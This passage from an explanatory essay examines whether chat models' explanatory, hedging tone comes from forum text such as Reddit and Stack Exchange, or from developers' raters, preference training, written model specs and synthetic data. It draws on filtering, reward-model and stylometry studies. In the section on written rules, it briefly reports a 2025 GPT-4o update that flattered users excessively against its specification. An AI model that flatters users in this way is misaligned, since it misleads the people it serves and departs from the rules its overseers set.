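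ELI5 is also the part of Reddit that best fits the forum account. Its rules require direct replies to be explanations and forbid replies that are only jokes or anecdotes, so a top answer is likely to explain and to leave out most personal testimony, as a chat model does. But this makes ELI5 untypical of Reddit. A filter trained on it may pass on an explanatory style, which textbooks and popular science magazines share, more than the style of a forum.

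The other half of the good examples creates a bigger problem for the forum account, because it consists of chatbot text. Suppose the phrase "this means" appears 10 times per ten thousand words on ordinary web pages, 10 times in ELI5 answers and 50 times in GPT-4's responses. If the two halves contain equal amounts of text, the rate in the good examples is

$$\frac{10 + 50}{2} = 30,$$

or three times the ordinary rate. The classifier would probably learn to favour the phrase, although ELI5 users in this invented example write it no more often than anyone else. It could just as well learn to favour a phrase that only ELI5 users overuse. A page's score doesn't reveal which half of the examples it resembles, and the comparison of filters did not test either half alone.

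The pages contain little chatbot text, because the crawl ended within about a month of ChatGPT's release. A model trained on them learns almost entirely from human writing, but a filter chose that writing partly for its similarity to GPT-4's output. This fits the rival account at least as well as the forum account.

### What the filter keeps

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined how the filter changes a corpus. They trained classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They then selected the 30 billion tokens with the highest DCLM scores and compared each category's share before and after. They did the same with FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores pages for educational value. The table gives the main changes, as percentages of the corpus.

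| Format | Before filtering | After DCLM filter | After FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.0 | 16.2 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
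| Product pages | 11.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The DCLM filter roughly triples the share of question-and-answer forums such as Quora and Stack Exchange, and raises the share of comment sections and discussion forums by half. Together these formats grow from 9.1% to 15.0% of the corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter shrinks them to 5.6% and more than quadruples the share of encyclopedia-like knowledge articles. The choice of filter can therefore change the share of forum text in a modern corpus nearly threefold.

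Even after the DCLM filter, 85% of the text comes from non-forum formats, and there is more text from personal blogs than from forums. The filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and nearly doubles that of knowledge articles, so it is hard to say that it moves the text towards the sound of Reddit. The comment section category also includes comments under blog posts and news articles as well as Reddit threads, because the language model that Wettig and colleagues used for labelling could not reliably tell comment sections from discussion forums.

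The mix of topics changes too. Science and technology pages double from 4.1% to 8.4%, while pages on homes and hobbies, which would include advice about a smelly washing machine, fall from 5.9% to 2.4%. A filter sensitive only to tone should not change the mix this way unless writers on some topics use that tone more.

In a further experiment, Wettig and colleagues built a corpus with the same shares of topics and formats as the DCLM selection, but chose pages at random within each category. A model trained on it gained only 35% as much on their tests as a model trained on the real selection. The figure for FineWeb-Edu was 84%. The DCLM result suggests that most of that filter's benefit comes from which blog posts or forum threads it picks, not from how many. It may pick the more explanatory ones, but it may also pick those with fewer spelling mistakes or less repetition. The researchers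 did not measure how much explaining, balancing or hedging the pages contained.

The drop in news articles from 9.0% to 3.9% hints that style matters. A news report can be careful, grammatical and informative and still have few of the phrases found in an ELI5 answer or a chatbot's response. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a DCLM-type classifier that gave well-formed, news-like text a quality score of 0%. This is one example, not a survey of news writing, but it is consistent with the drop.

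Tests of other filters give more direct evidence that style affects scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters from the chip company NVIDIA, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and the rewriting moved 5% to 7% of the pages from below the usual cut-off to above it. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

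Quality filters can thus carry a style into a corpus, as the forum account requires. But this experiment used Wikipedia's style and did not include the DCLM filter. A chat model, Qwen 2.5, also did the rewriting, so the filters may have responded partly to chatbot prose. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from scores that another chat model gave to web pages. When students scored 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a model's.

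*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) raises the more basic objection that quality filters improve models mainly by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep do not particularly resemble the good examples. Its experiments also show that a classifier can learn irrelevant features, such as treating shortness as a sign of quality when the good examples came from a dataset of short texts. Removing the longer good examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the ordinary pages to those of the good examples. If the paper's argument applies to the DCLM filter, the pages it keeps could be free of spam and advertising without sounding much like ELI5.

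The increase in question-and-answer forums shows that some resemblance gets through the filter. How much of the tone comes with it is unknown. Measuring that would require counting hedges and causal words in the same corpus before and after filtering.

### Forum votes as preference data

Forums contain millions of ready-made comparisons for preference training. If two replies to a question have different scores, a developer can treat the higher-scoring reply as the winner and train a reward model on the pair. This may affect a chat model more than adding forum text to its training corpus, because preference training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit.

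Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, including ELI5 and others for legal and medical questions. In each pair, the higher-scoring comment is the newer one, so its lead can't come from having been visible for longer. Meta used part of this dataset to train the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, along with about a million comparisons from Stack Exchange. Comparisons based on forum votes made up 38% of the 2.9 million that Meta listed, although it gave more weight in training to comparisons by its own raters.

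Even earlier, in 2021, Anthropic researchers trained reward models first on forum votes and similar public data, then on a small number of comparisons by hired raters. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the main benefit as efficiency, since a reward model already trained on forum data needs fewer comparisons from raters. The reward model could keep the voters' taste in writing even after training on the raters' comparisons, especially if those comparisons are few.

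Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and trained a separate reward model on each set. They then checked how often each model agreed with the choices people made when comparing chatbot answers on the public website Chatbot Arena. The model trained on Reddit votes agreed 55.1% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Stack Exchange model 62.8%. Guessing would give 50%. The Stack Exchange model also scored highest on the four other benchmarks, so the researchers used only Stack Exchange votes for the full project, with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

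This result counts somewhat against the claim that the chat tone is specifically Reddit's. If Reddit voters and chatbot users rewarded the same manner of writing, a reward model trained on Reddit votes should predict chatbot users' preferences much better than chance. But the low score could have other causes. Reddit votes are noisy, since jokes and early comments attract them, and chatbot users also reward accuracy, which a model may not learn from votes on ordinary conversation.

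The votes do seem to reflect more than the topic of an answer. A reward model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.9% of the time, about as often as one trained on the whole site. Some quality that mathematicians reward in one another's answers also matters in general conversation. It could be an explanatory tone, but it could also be correctness, relevance or clarity.

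At scale, Stack Exchange votes seem to discourage the long answers for which chat models are known. Early in training, the reward model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had, because it had learned the easy rule that longer is better. With more data, it improved on the second group and stayed accurate on the first. When the researchers had it choose the best of 256 answers from a chat model, its choices became shorter as training went on, and the largest reward model chose shorter answers than a smaller one. However, short answers can still explain and hedge, and the project did not measure how often they did either.

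The researchers also added their reward model to Qwen's internal preference training and reported gains of 4% to 8% on the company's own tests, so a major developer was still experimenting with forum votes in 2025. Forum votes add less as other data grows. In reward models with 7 billion parameters, training first on forum votes raised the score on one chat benchmark by 6.7% when about 7,000 other comparisons followed, but by 3.1% when 800,000 did. Large developers can afford many comparisons of their own, so forum votes may matter least in the models that most people use.

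### What karma rewards

Both the DCLM filter and the preference datasets depend on what Reddit users vote for. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied these votes using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities, written between May and September 2020. They compared posts in the top quarter of their community's scores for the month with posts in the bottom half. They only compared posts from the same community whose authors had similar records, and they accounted for the day and hour of posting. These adjustments make it more plausible that wording affected the votes, but cannot rule out hidden differences, such as how interesting a post's subject was.

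The results are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in a feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature makes a high score more likely.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio for a high score |
|---|---|
| Easy to read | 1.40 |
| Comparisons ("greater", "best") | 1.03 |
| Causal words ("because") | 1.02 |
| General informality | 0.98 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.95 |
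| Conjunctions ("and", "whereas") | 0.92 |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 |

Voters thus reward part of the chat tone with karma. They favour causal language and disfavour toxicity and general informality, but they slightly penalise hedging. The hedging penalty also appears in awards, which users paid for at the time. Readability has a much larger effect than any of these. Text with shorter words and sentences scores as more readable, but the chat models that Nieth and colleagues tested used longer words than people in every register.

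Most of these effects are tiny. For a post with a 25% chance of a high score, one standard deviation more tentative language lowers the chance to about 24.4%, and the same increase in causal language raises it to about 25.4%. Preference training could magnify these effects. As a rough illustration, suppose training used a reward model based on karma, whose preference between two answers matched these odds ratios, and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example. Training would then multiply the odds of the answer with more causal language by $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$ and those of the answer with more tentative language by $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, so the model would hedge less and give more explanations.

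This is a problem for the strong form of the Reddit voice claim, in which forums supply both the hedging and the explaining. However, the study covers posts, while the filters and preference datasets use replies. Readers may welcome hedging more in medical advice than in a post that opens a discussion. In the audit of Reddit Answers, higher-scoring comments were more formal and less personal, which fits the chat tone better.

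Balancing is even harder to trace to votes. The DCLM filter uses only the best answer to each ELI5 question, and a preference pair ranks one reply above another. Neither method rewards a thread for containing two opposing replies that are useful together. A single answer can weigh both sides, but these studies don't show whether voters favor answers that do.

### Forum answers as model answers

Forum writing enters a chat model most directly through instruction tuning. The best-known case is LIMA, a 2023 project in which Meta and its academic partners tuned a Llama model on only 1,000 examples. These included 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 150 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts community, 200 examples from the how-to site wikiHow, and 200 that the researchers wrote. The tuned model behaved like a competent assistant, which suggests that a few hundred forum answers can help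 set a chat model's manner.

The selection rules weaken this evidence for a forum tone. The researchers took highly voted Stack Exchange answers but excluded any that were short, used the first person (as in "my last machine") or referred to other answers. They chose Reddit material by hand because they judged many popular answers there to be jokes or trolling. In the answers they wrote themselves, they aimed for the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

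LIMA's forum examples carried a tone that the researchers had already chosen. They were looking for answers that sounded like an assistant, and Stack Exchange happened to have many. The explanations may have come from forum users, but the researchers chose to leave out personal testimony.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. Most of its training questions came from the Reddit forum ELI5, but hired writers composed the example answers after searching the web, and raters then compared answers that the model had produced. ELI5 supplied the topics and the demand for an explanation, while the writers and raters decided what a good explanation sounded like. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

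## The view that chat training and developers' choices set the tone

The rival view is that WebGPT's reliance on hired writers and raters is typical. Developers choose the example answers, the raters, the written rules and the older chatbots whose text goes into the training data. Any of these choices could make a model explain, balance opposing views and hedge, even if it learned many other ways to write in pretraining.

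Chat training can outweigh a very large difference in model size. OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, by putting GPT-3 through instruction tuning and preference training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of one InstructGPT model to those of a plain GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. They were judging usefulness as well as manner, so the result doesn't show how much chat training affects tone.

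### What raters reward

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Any one rater may choose the hedged answer for one question and the plain one for the next, while a small majority of all the choices still favours hedging.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of chat training on single words. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model from 2024, the first halves of nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts and had them write the rest. The chat version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version used it 4 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, although the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences. Of the 32 words that other researchers had already identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the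 chat version.

The two researchers then tested whether people like such words. For each of 30 topics, they picked two abstracts of similar length that the chat model had written, one with many of its favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had about 4,000 ratings, and in 52.4% of these the participant preferred the abstract with more of the words.

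Under the formula for preference training, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6 if $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 120 if $\beta = 0.02$. So a preference this small could explain either a modest change or a very large one, depending on the value of $\beta$, which developers often keep private.

The preference itself is also uncertain. The main test treated all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between topics, but its reported significance test compared the preference with zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference 1.5 standard errors above 50% and makes it not statistically significant by the usual standard.

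"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation well either. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, yet raters may have disliked it, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with chatbots. The chat version of Llama had also been through instruction tuning, which could have introduced some of the words. Juzek and Ward think that unlikely, but their comparison can't rule it out.

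### Raters' own English

Raters might also favour the kind of English they write themselves. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested this with two Meta models, LLaMA 2 (2023) and LLaMA 3.1 (2024). Between the two releases, the data company Scale AI closed its rating platform to workers in Nigeria. Meta has not said who its raters were, so Chooi infers from the timing and from Meta's probable use of Scale AI that Nigerians helped to train LLaMA 2 but not LLaMA 3.1.

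Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same prompts and counted every pair of neighbouring words. The next step was to measure how far each model's counts were from those in a collection of Nigerian English and one of American English. The distance $d$ is 0 for identical counts and 1 for texts with no word pairs in common. A model's position between the two varieties is then

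$$\Delta = d(\text{model, American}) - d(\text{model, Nigerian}),$$

and the effect of chat training is $\Delta_{\text{chat}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. The two base versions had similar positions. Chat training moved LLaMA 2 towards Nigerian English and moved LLaMA 3.1 away from it by a smaller amount.

The individual word pairs seem to show the same pattern. Those that linked LLaMA 2's chat version to Nigerian English included "it is" and "is not", while "it's a" and "it's not" linked LLaMA 3.1's to American English. Chooi connects this to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where people learn the language mainly at school.

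But both results may reflect formality. The Nigerian collection contained only written texts, while the word pairs on the American side include "do you", "I was" and "and then", which suggest conversation and storytelling. A model that became more formal for any reason would have moved towards the Nigerian collection, even if no Nigerians had rated its answers. Chooi acknowledges that the collections differ in more than national variety. The ranking of word pairs also compares the change in one model with the change in the other, so it doesn't prove that LLaMA 3.1 gained contractions. Both models could have lost contractions, with LLaMA 2 losing more.

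The study also doesn't explain chat models' use of "delve", which some commentators attribute to Nigerian raters. The word appeared 7 times in the text from LLaMA 2's chat version and 12 times in a similar amount from LLaMA 3.1's. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that the use of "delve" depended on Nigerian raters.

The study still supports the rival account in a broader way. One company's two base models had similar positions on this scale, but chat training moved them in opposite directions. The raters could have caused this change in formality, but so could the example answers, which may have differed between the two generations.

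### What voters on Chatbot Arena reward

Visitors' votes on the Chatbot Arena website provide much larger samples. Its ranking rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the reward model formula. Each chatbot has a strength $\theta$, and the difference between two strengths determines the chance that one beats the other. A chatbot that wins because its answers are long would get a high $\theta$, so the site's operators added terms for style:

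$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}.$$

Here $z_k$ measures how much more of style feature $k$ there is in answer $A$ than in answer $B$. For length, it starts from

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B},$$

so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The operators then rescaled the features to make them comparable. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the estimated effect of each feature on votes. The table gives the values from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), and from an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, who used a language model to label the mood of each chatbot's replies.

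| Feature | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive mood | – | 0.029 |
| Positive mood | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral mood | – | −0.026 |
| Negative mood | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative mood | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest effect. Between otherwise equal chatbots, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51%. Even so, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place down to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. Both models are now old, but developers probably still have an incentive to favor longer, more formatted answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for length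 and formatting.

A preference for length could encourage a model to explain and add caveats, since both take up space. But voters may just like complete answers, and none of the terms measures balancing or hedging. The results on mood suggest that voters do not favour the neutral part of the chat tone. Neutral answers, which the labelling instructions described as calm, factual and showing little emotion, won only 41% of votes against positive ones. That figure is not adjusted for length or chatbot quality, and the adjusted effects are small. Even so, training a model on these votes would probably make it longer-winded and more cheerful, though it is less clear that the model would become more like an encyclopedia.

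All of this evidence is observational, as the site's operators point out. Longer answers may contain better reasoning, so part of the length effect may reflect quality. However, *Style Over Substance* (2025) provides separate evidence that raters can mistake form for quality. Its raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### Habits that no rater chose

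Preference training can also teach a habit that raters never rewarded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the winning answer, $y^-$ is the losing one, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities the model gives an answer before and during this training. The quantity falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The formula doesn't identify which difference made the winner better. If winners are usually more accurate and also contain more emojis, the model can learn both.

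Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, produced this effect with pairs of answers from Gemma 2 and Mistral. In one version of their data, the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, always counted as the winner. Gemma also used more emojis, and the models they trained on these pairs picked up such differences in style. In another version, a reward model chose the winner in each of the same pairs, and Gemma's answer won about 70% of the time.

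The results differed sharply for a small Llama 3.2 model. Before training, it won 14% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4 on a benchmark that adjusts for length. Training with the reward model's choices raised this to 20%, but training that always treated Gemma's answer as the winner lowered it to 10%. The model apparently learned Gemma's manner without enough of its quality. Developers who automatically treat a strong chatbot's answers as the winners could pass on its tone in the same way, even if nobody has judged that tone to be better.

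Juzek and Ward cite similar findings on emojis and bold type, where subtle differences in preference data led to large differences in a model's formatting. This can happen even if voters don't especially like emojis, whose estimated effect on Chatbot Arena votes was slightly negative.

Another proposed mechanism, known as typicality bias, could explain why chatbots' answers are so alike. People tend to find familiar text easier to read and may rate it more highly for that reason. Suppose the reward model's score is

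$$r = q + \alpha \log p,$$

where $q$ is the quality of an answer, $p$ is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias towards familiar text. If preference training fully reaches its target, the new probability is proportional to

$$p \, e^{r/\beta} = p^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \, e^{q/\beta}.$$

The exponent on $p$ is greater than 1, so common answers become more common. In a hypothetical case with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 5, and a model that originally chose between two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time would choose them 88% and 12% of the time. This could help explain why Nieth and colleagues found less variety in the models' texts than in human ones.

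Typicality bias magnifies whatever tone was most common before preference training. Raters with this bias would strengthen that tone whether it came from forums or textbooks, so the bias does not clearly favour the rival account.

### Written rules

The developers' own rules are the closest match to the chat tone. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Its default behaviours included "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient". A model that followed these rules would give balanced, hedged answers and explain them.

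Later versions kept much of this. The February 2025 rules, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, again call for objectivity and expressions of uncertainty. They also include "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which would encourage caveats on medical and legal questions. But they call for some directness too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI wanted its models to behave like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise.

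Companies also have reasons for caution that an anonymous forum user lacks. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Few people will blame Reddit if a user wrongly says that vinegar is safe for a washing machine, but the same advice from ChatGPT comes from a named company with hundreds of millions of users.

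Anthropic asks Claude for a similar mixture. The January 2026 version of its constitution tells Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, to express no more or less confidence than it has, and not to give vague answers just to avoid controversy. Taken literally, these rules mean Claude should hedge where there is real doubt and speak plainly elsewhere.

OpenAI has since moved away from detailed style rules. After adding a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), it made a larger revision on 29 October. This reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired most of the detailed style guidance (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). If those rules had been maintaining the chat tone, OpenAI's later models should gradually lose some of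 it. But they could also keep it because raters and example answers still favour it.

The dates count against the idea that published rules caused the tone. ChatGPT was already writing like an encyclopedia when Dentella's team tested it in November 2023, six months before OpenAI published the first Model Spec. OpenAI may have given its raters similar instructions in private, or it may have written down a manner its models already had because it wanted to keep it.

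Models also break their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between written specifications and models' behaviour, and cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, although the Model Spec forbade it. A rule affects tone only to the extent that training or instructions make the model follow it. The match between the rules and the chat tone is therefore good evidence of what developers want, but weaker evidence of what produced that tone.

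### Text from earlier chatbots

Once one chatbot has the tone, others can learn it from that chatbot's text. This could explain why models from competing companies came to sound similar, but not how the first one acquired the tone.

Developers' choices affect tone most directly through synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. When developers use a chatbot's responses as examples in instruction tuning, the new model also imitates their tone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that models trained on synthetic data can inherit many of the source model's habits. Synthetic text can also influence pretraining less directly, as when GPT-4's responses helped to train the DCLM filter.

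Chatbots can also change the style of human writing when they edit it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the complexity of the writing usually varied less from text to text. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, the variance of their complexity scores fell by half.

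Llama 3, however, made the abstracts more varied when the prompt asked for corrections to syntax and grammar. The three models date from 2024 or earlier, and complexity is only loosely related to explaining or hedging. But the experiment shows how a person's own story can reach the web in a more uniform style, where a later model may learn from it.

A good deal of chatbot text is now online. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The detector had flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, so a small part of these totals is probably human writing flagged by mistake.

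In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com sites and 4.6% on .org sites, but only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who collects new text mainly from universities and governments will therefore get much less flagged text than one who collects it from across the web.

The marketing firm Graphite found that AI wrote about half of new articles of at least 100 words, as reported in The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). That share has barely changed since January 2025. Pew's lower figure doesn't conflict with this, because Pew sampled pages of every kind rather than only articles.

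Familiar chatbot habits have become more common on the web over the same period. Pew compared successive snapshots of pages published after ChatGPT's release and found that em dashes and words such as "delve" and "testament" roughly doubled in frequency between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, though the words had peaked before the end of that period. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), Bestvater suggested that the words may have declined because people are changing how they write to avoid sounding like AI. Pew didn't count hedges or causal words, so its figures show that chatbot text is widespread, but not that the web as a whole has taken on the chat tone.

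Some forum comments are machine-written. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) analysed 9 million comments of at least 250 tokens, posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They counted only the comments their detector flagged with very high confidence. The share was very small overall but reached 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in r/askscience that July. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%. Because they left out short comments and doubtful cases, they probably missed a lot of machine-written text.

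Machine-written text was more common in communities for technical knowledge and social support, where people go for answers and advice. It also contained more warmth and recognition of other users than human comments did, much like an AI assistant's replies. These communities are the most likely source of a forum-based chat tone, so chatbot text there makes the two explanations especially hard to separate.

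Votes did not reliably filter out this text. La Cava and colleagues found that it scored about as well as human writing, and in a few cases better. Some chatbot answers could therefore have been voted up and passed on as examples of good human writing. The finding seems to conflict with Steve Huffman's remark that Reddit's users recognise machine-written posts and vote them down, although users may have become better at spotting them since 2024.

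### Telling the models apart

Differences in how chatbots write also support the rival account. Developers train them on much of the same web text, including public crawls, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. If that text determined how they write, their answers should be hard to tell apart.

Chat models are easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which one wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so much of the difference lies in which words the models use. In tests with smaller models, asking for short answers or plain formatting lowered the accuracy only slightly.

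Some of the differences are in detail and formality. Sun's team describe ChatGPT's answers as detailed and in-depth and Claude's as more concise and direct. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* reports that, in short texts about diabetes, ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the opposite.

However, the models already differed before chat training, so this argument starts from a false assumption. When Sun's team had four base models continue text from web pages, a classifier identified the right model 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With special characters such as punctuation removed, its accuracy was 75.4% for the base models and 93.8% for their chat versions. Chat training may have made the models more distinctive, but the base and chat models had different prompts, so the size of the increase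 is uncertain.

A classifier can also succeed without any large difference in tone. Suppose two chatbots differ in 50 unrelated habits, such as how often they write "certainly" or "based on", and the gap in each habit is only half a standard deviation ($d = 0.5$). A classifier that combines all 50 will be right about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5 \times \sqrt{50}}{2}\right) \approx 96\%$$

of the time, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both chatbots could still explain, balance and hedge at exactly the same rate.

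The shared tone and each model's distinctive habits can therefore have different causes. Forum text might have taught every model to explain, while each company's raters and example answers taught its own model a few characteristic phrases. But the shared tone could equally come from chat training, because companies hire similar raters, write similar rules and train on one another's text. Both explanations are consistent with the high accuracy in telling models apart.

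Changes within one company's models are stronger evidence because they involve the tone itself. Chat training moved LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 in different directions from similar starting points. OpenAI has also adjusted the tone of models already in use. In May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural and give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers, and in October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, according to notes Releasebot collected. OpenAI did not say how it made these changes, but repeating pretraining to make them would be very expensive. Developers can evidently adjust parts of the tone late in training, wherever those parts came from.

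## Whether models have the tone before chat training

Base models should already have the chat tone if the forum account is right, and mostly lack it if the rival account is right. This is a more direct test than the change to GPT-6, which OpenAI made more concise long after pretraining, because that change doesn't show how the model wrote before its chat training. Researchers can compare a base model with its chat version only when a developer has released both, so most of the evidence comes from open models, especially Meta's Llama family.

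### Continuing human texts

Bassignana's team found that chat models continued Reddit posts in a style unlike the original authors', but they had no base models for comparison. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) compared base and chat models on other kinds of writing. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each of 12,000 human texts and had them write the next 500, to compare with the author's own continuation. The texts were journal articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and scripts, and the team repeated the experiment on a second collection of American English. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

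The base models received only the opening. The chat models also received an instruction to keep its style, tone and diction. The researchers counted 66 of Biber's grammatical features in every continuation.

The Llama base models used these features at rates close to those of human writers, but the chat models did not. Chat models wrote two to five times as many present participial clauses as people did (for example, "she left the room, closing the door behind her") and 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". This makes their prose dense and heavy with nouns, even in stories. GPT-4o also used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did, while the base models' word choices were much closer to those of people.

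The base models still did not write exactly like people. A classifier using only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of the machine-written texts as human. Even if all of those came from the two Llama base models, which wrote a third of the machine texts, only about 13% of their writing passed as human. Some habits were also present before chat training. Every Llama version, base or chat, used fewer downtoners ("barely", "nearly") than people, while both GPT-4o models used more. Downtoners are closely related to hedges, so chat training does not seem to have made Llama overuse this kind of softening.

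Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar method with 16 models in English and Czech. They also gave each model the first 500 words of a text, but they scored the continuations on Biber's broader dimensions, of which there are six for English. Their measure for each dimension $d$ is

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average gap between human and model continuations}}{\text{standard error of the gap between two halves of a human text}}.$$

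The denominator allows for the fact that people's style also shifts within a text. For instance, on the scale from involved to informational writing, the second halves of the English texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first halves. The overall score is the length of the vector of gaps, $B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$, so a model that is off by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another scores 5. Because standard errors shrink as the number of texts grows, the scores are better for ranking models on one collection than for comparing English with Czech.

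The largest Llama 3.1 base model scored best in English. Its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, although it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. It was especially good on one dimension where most other models went wrong. Those models spelled out what they referred to ("the shop that sells the seals") where a human author would have relied on context ("that place over there"). Most models also shifted towards informational prose.

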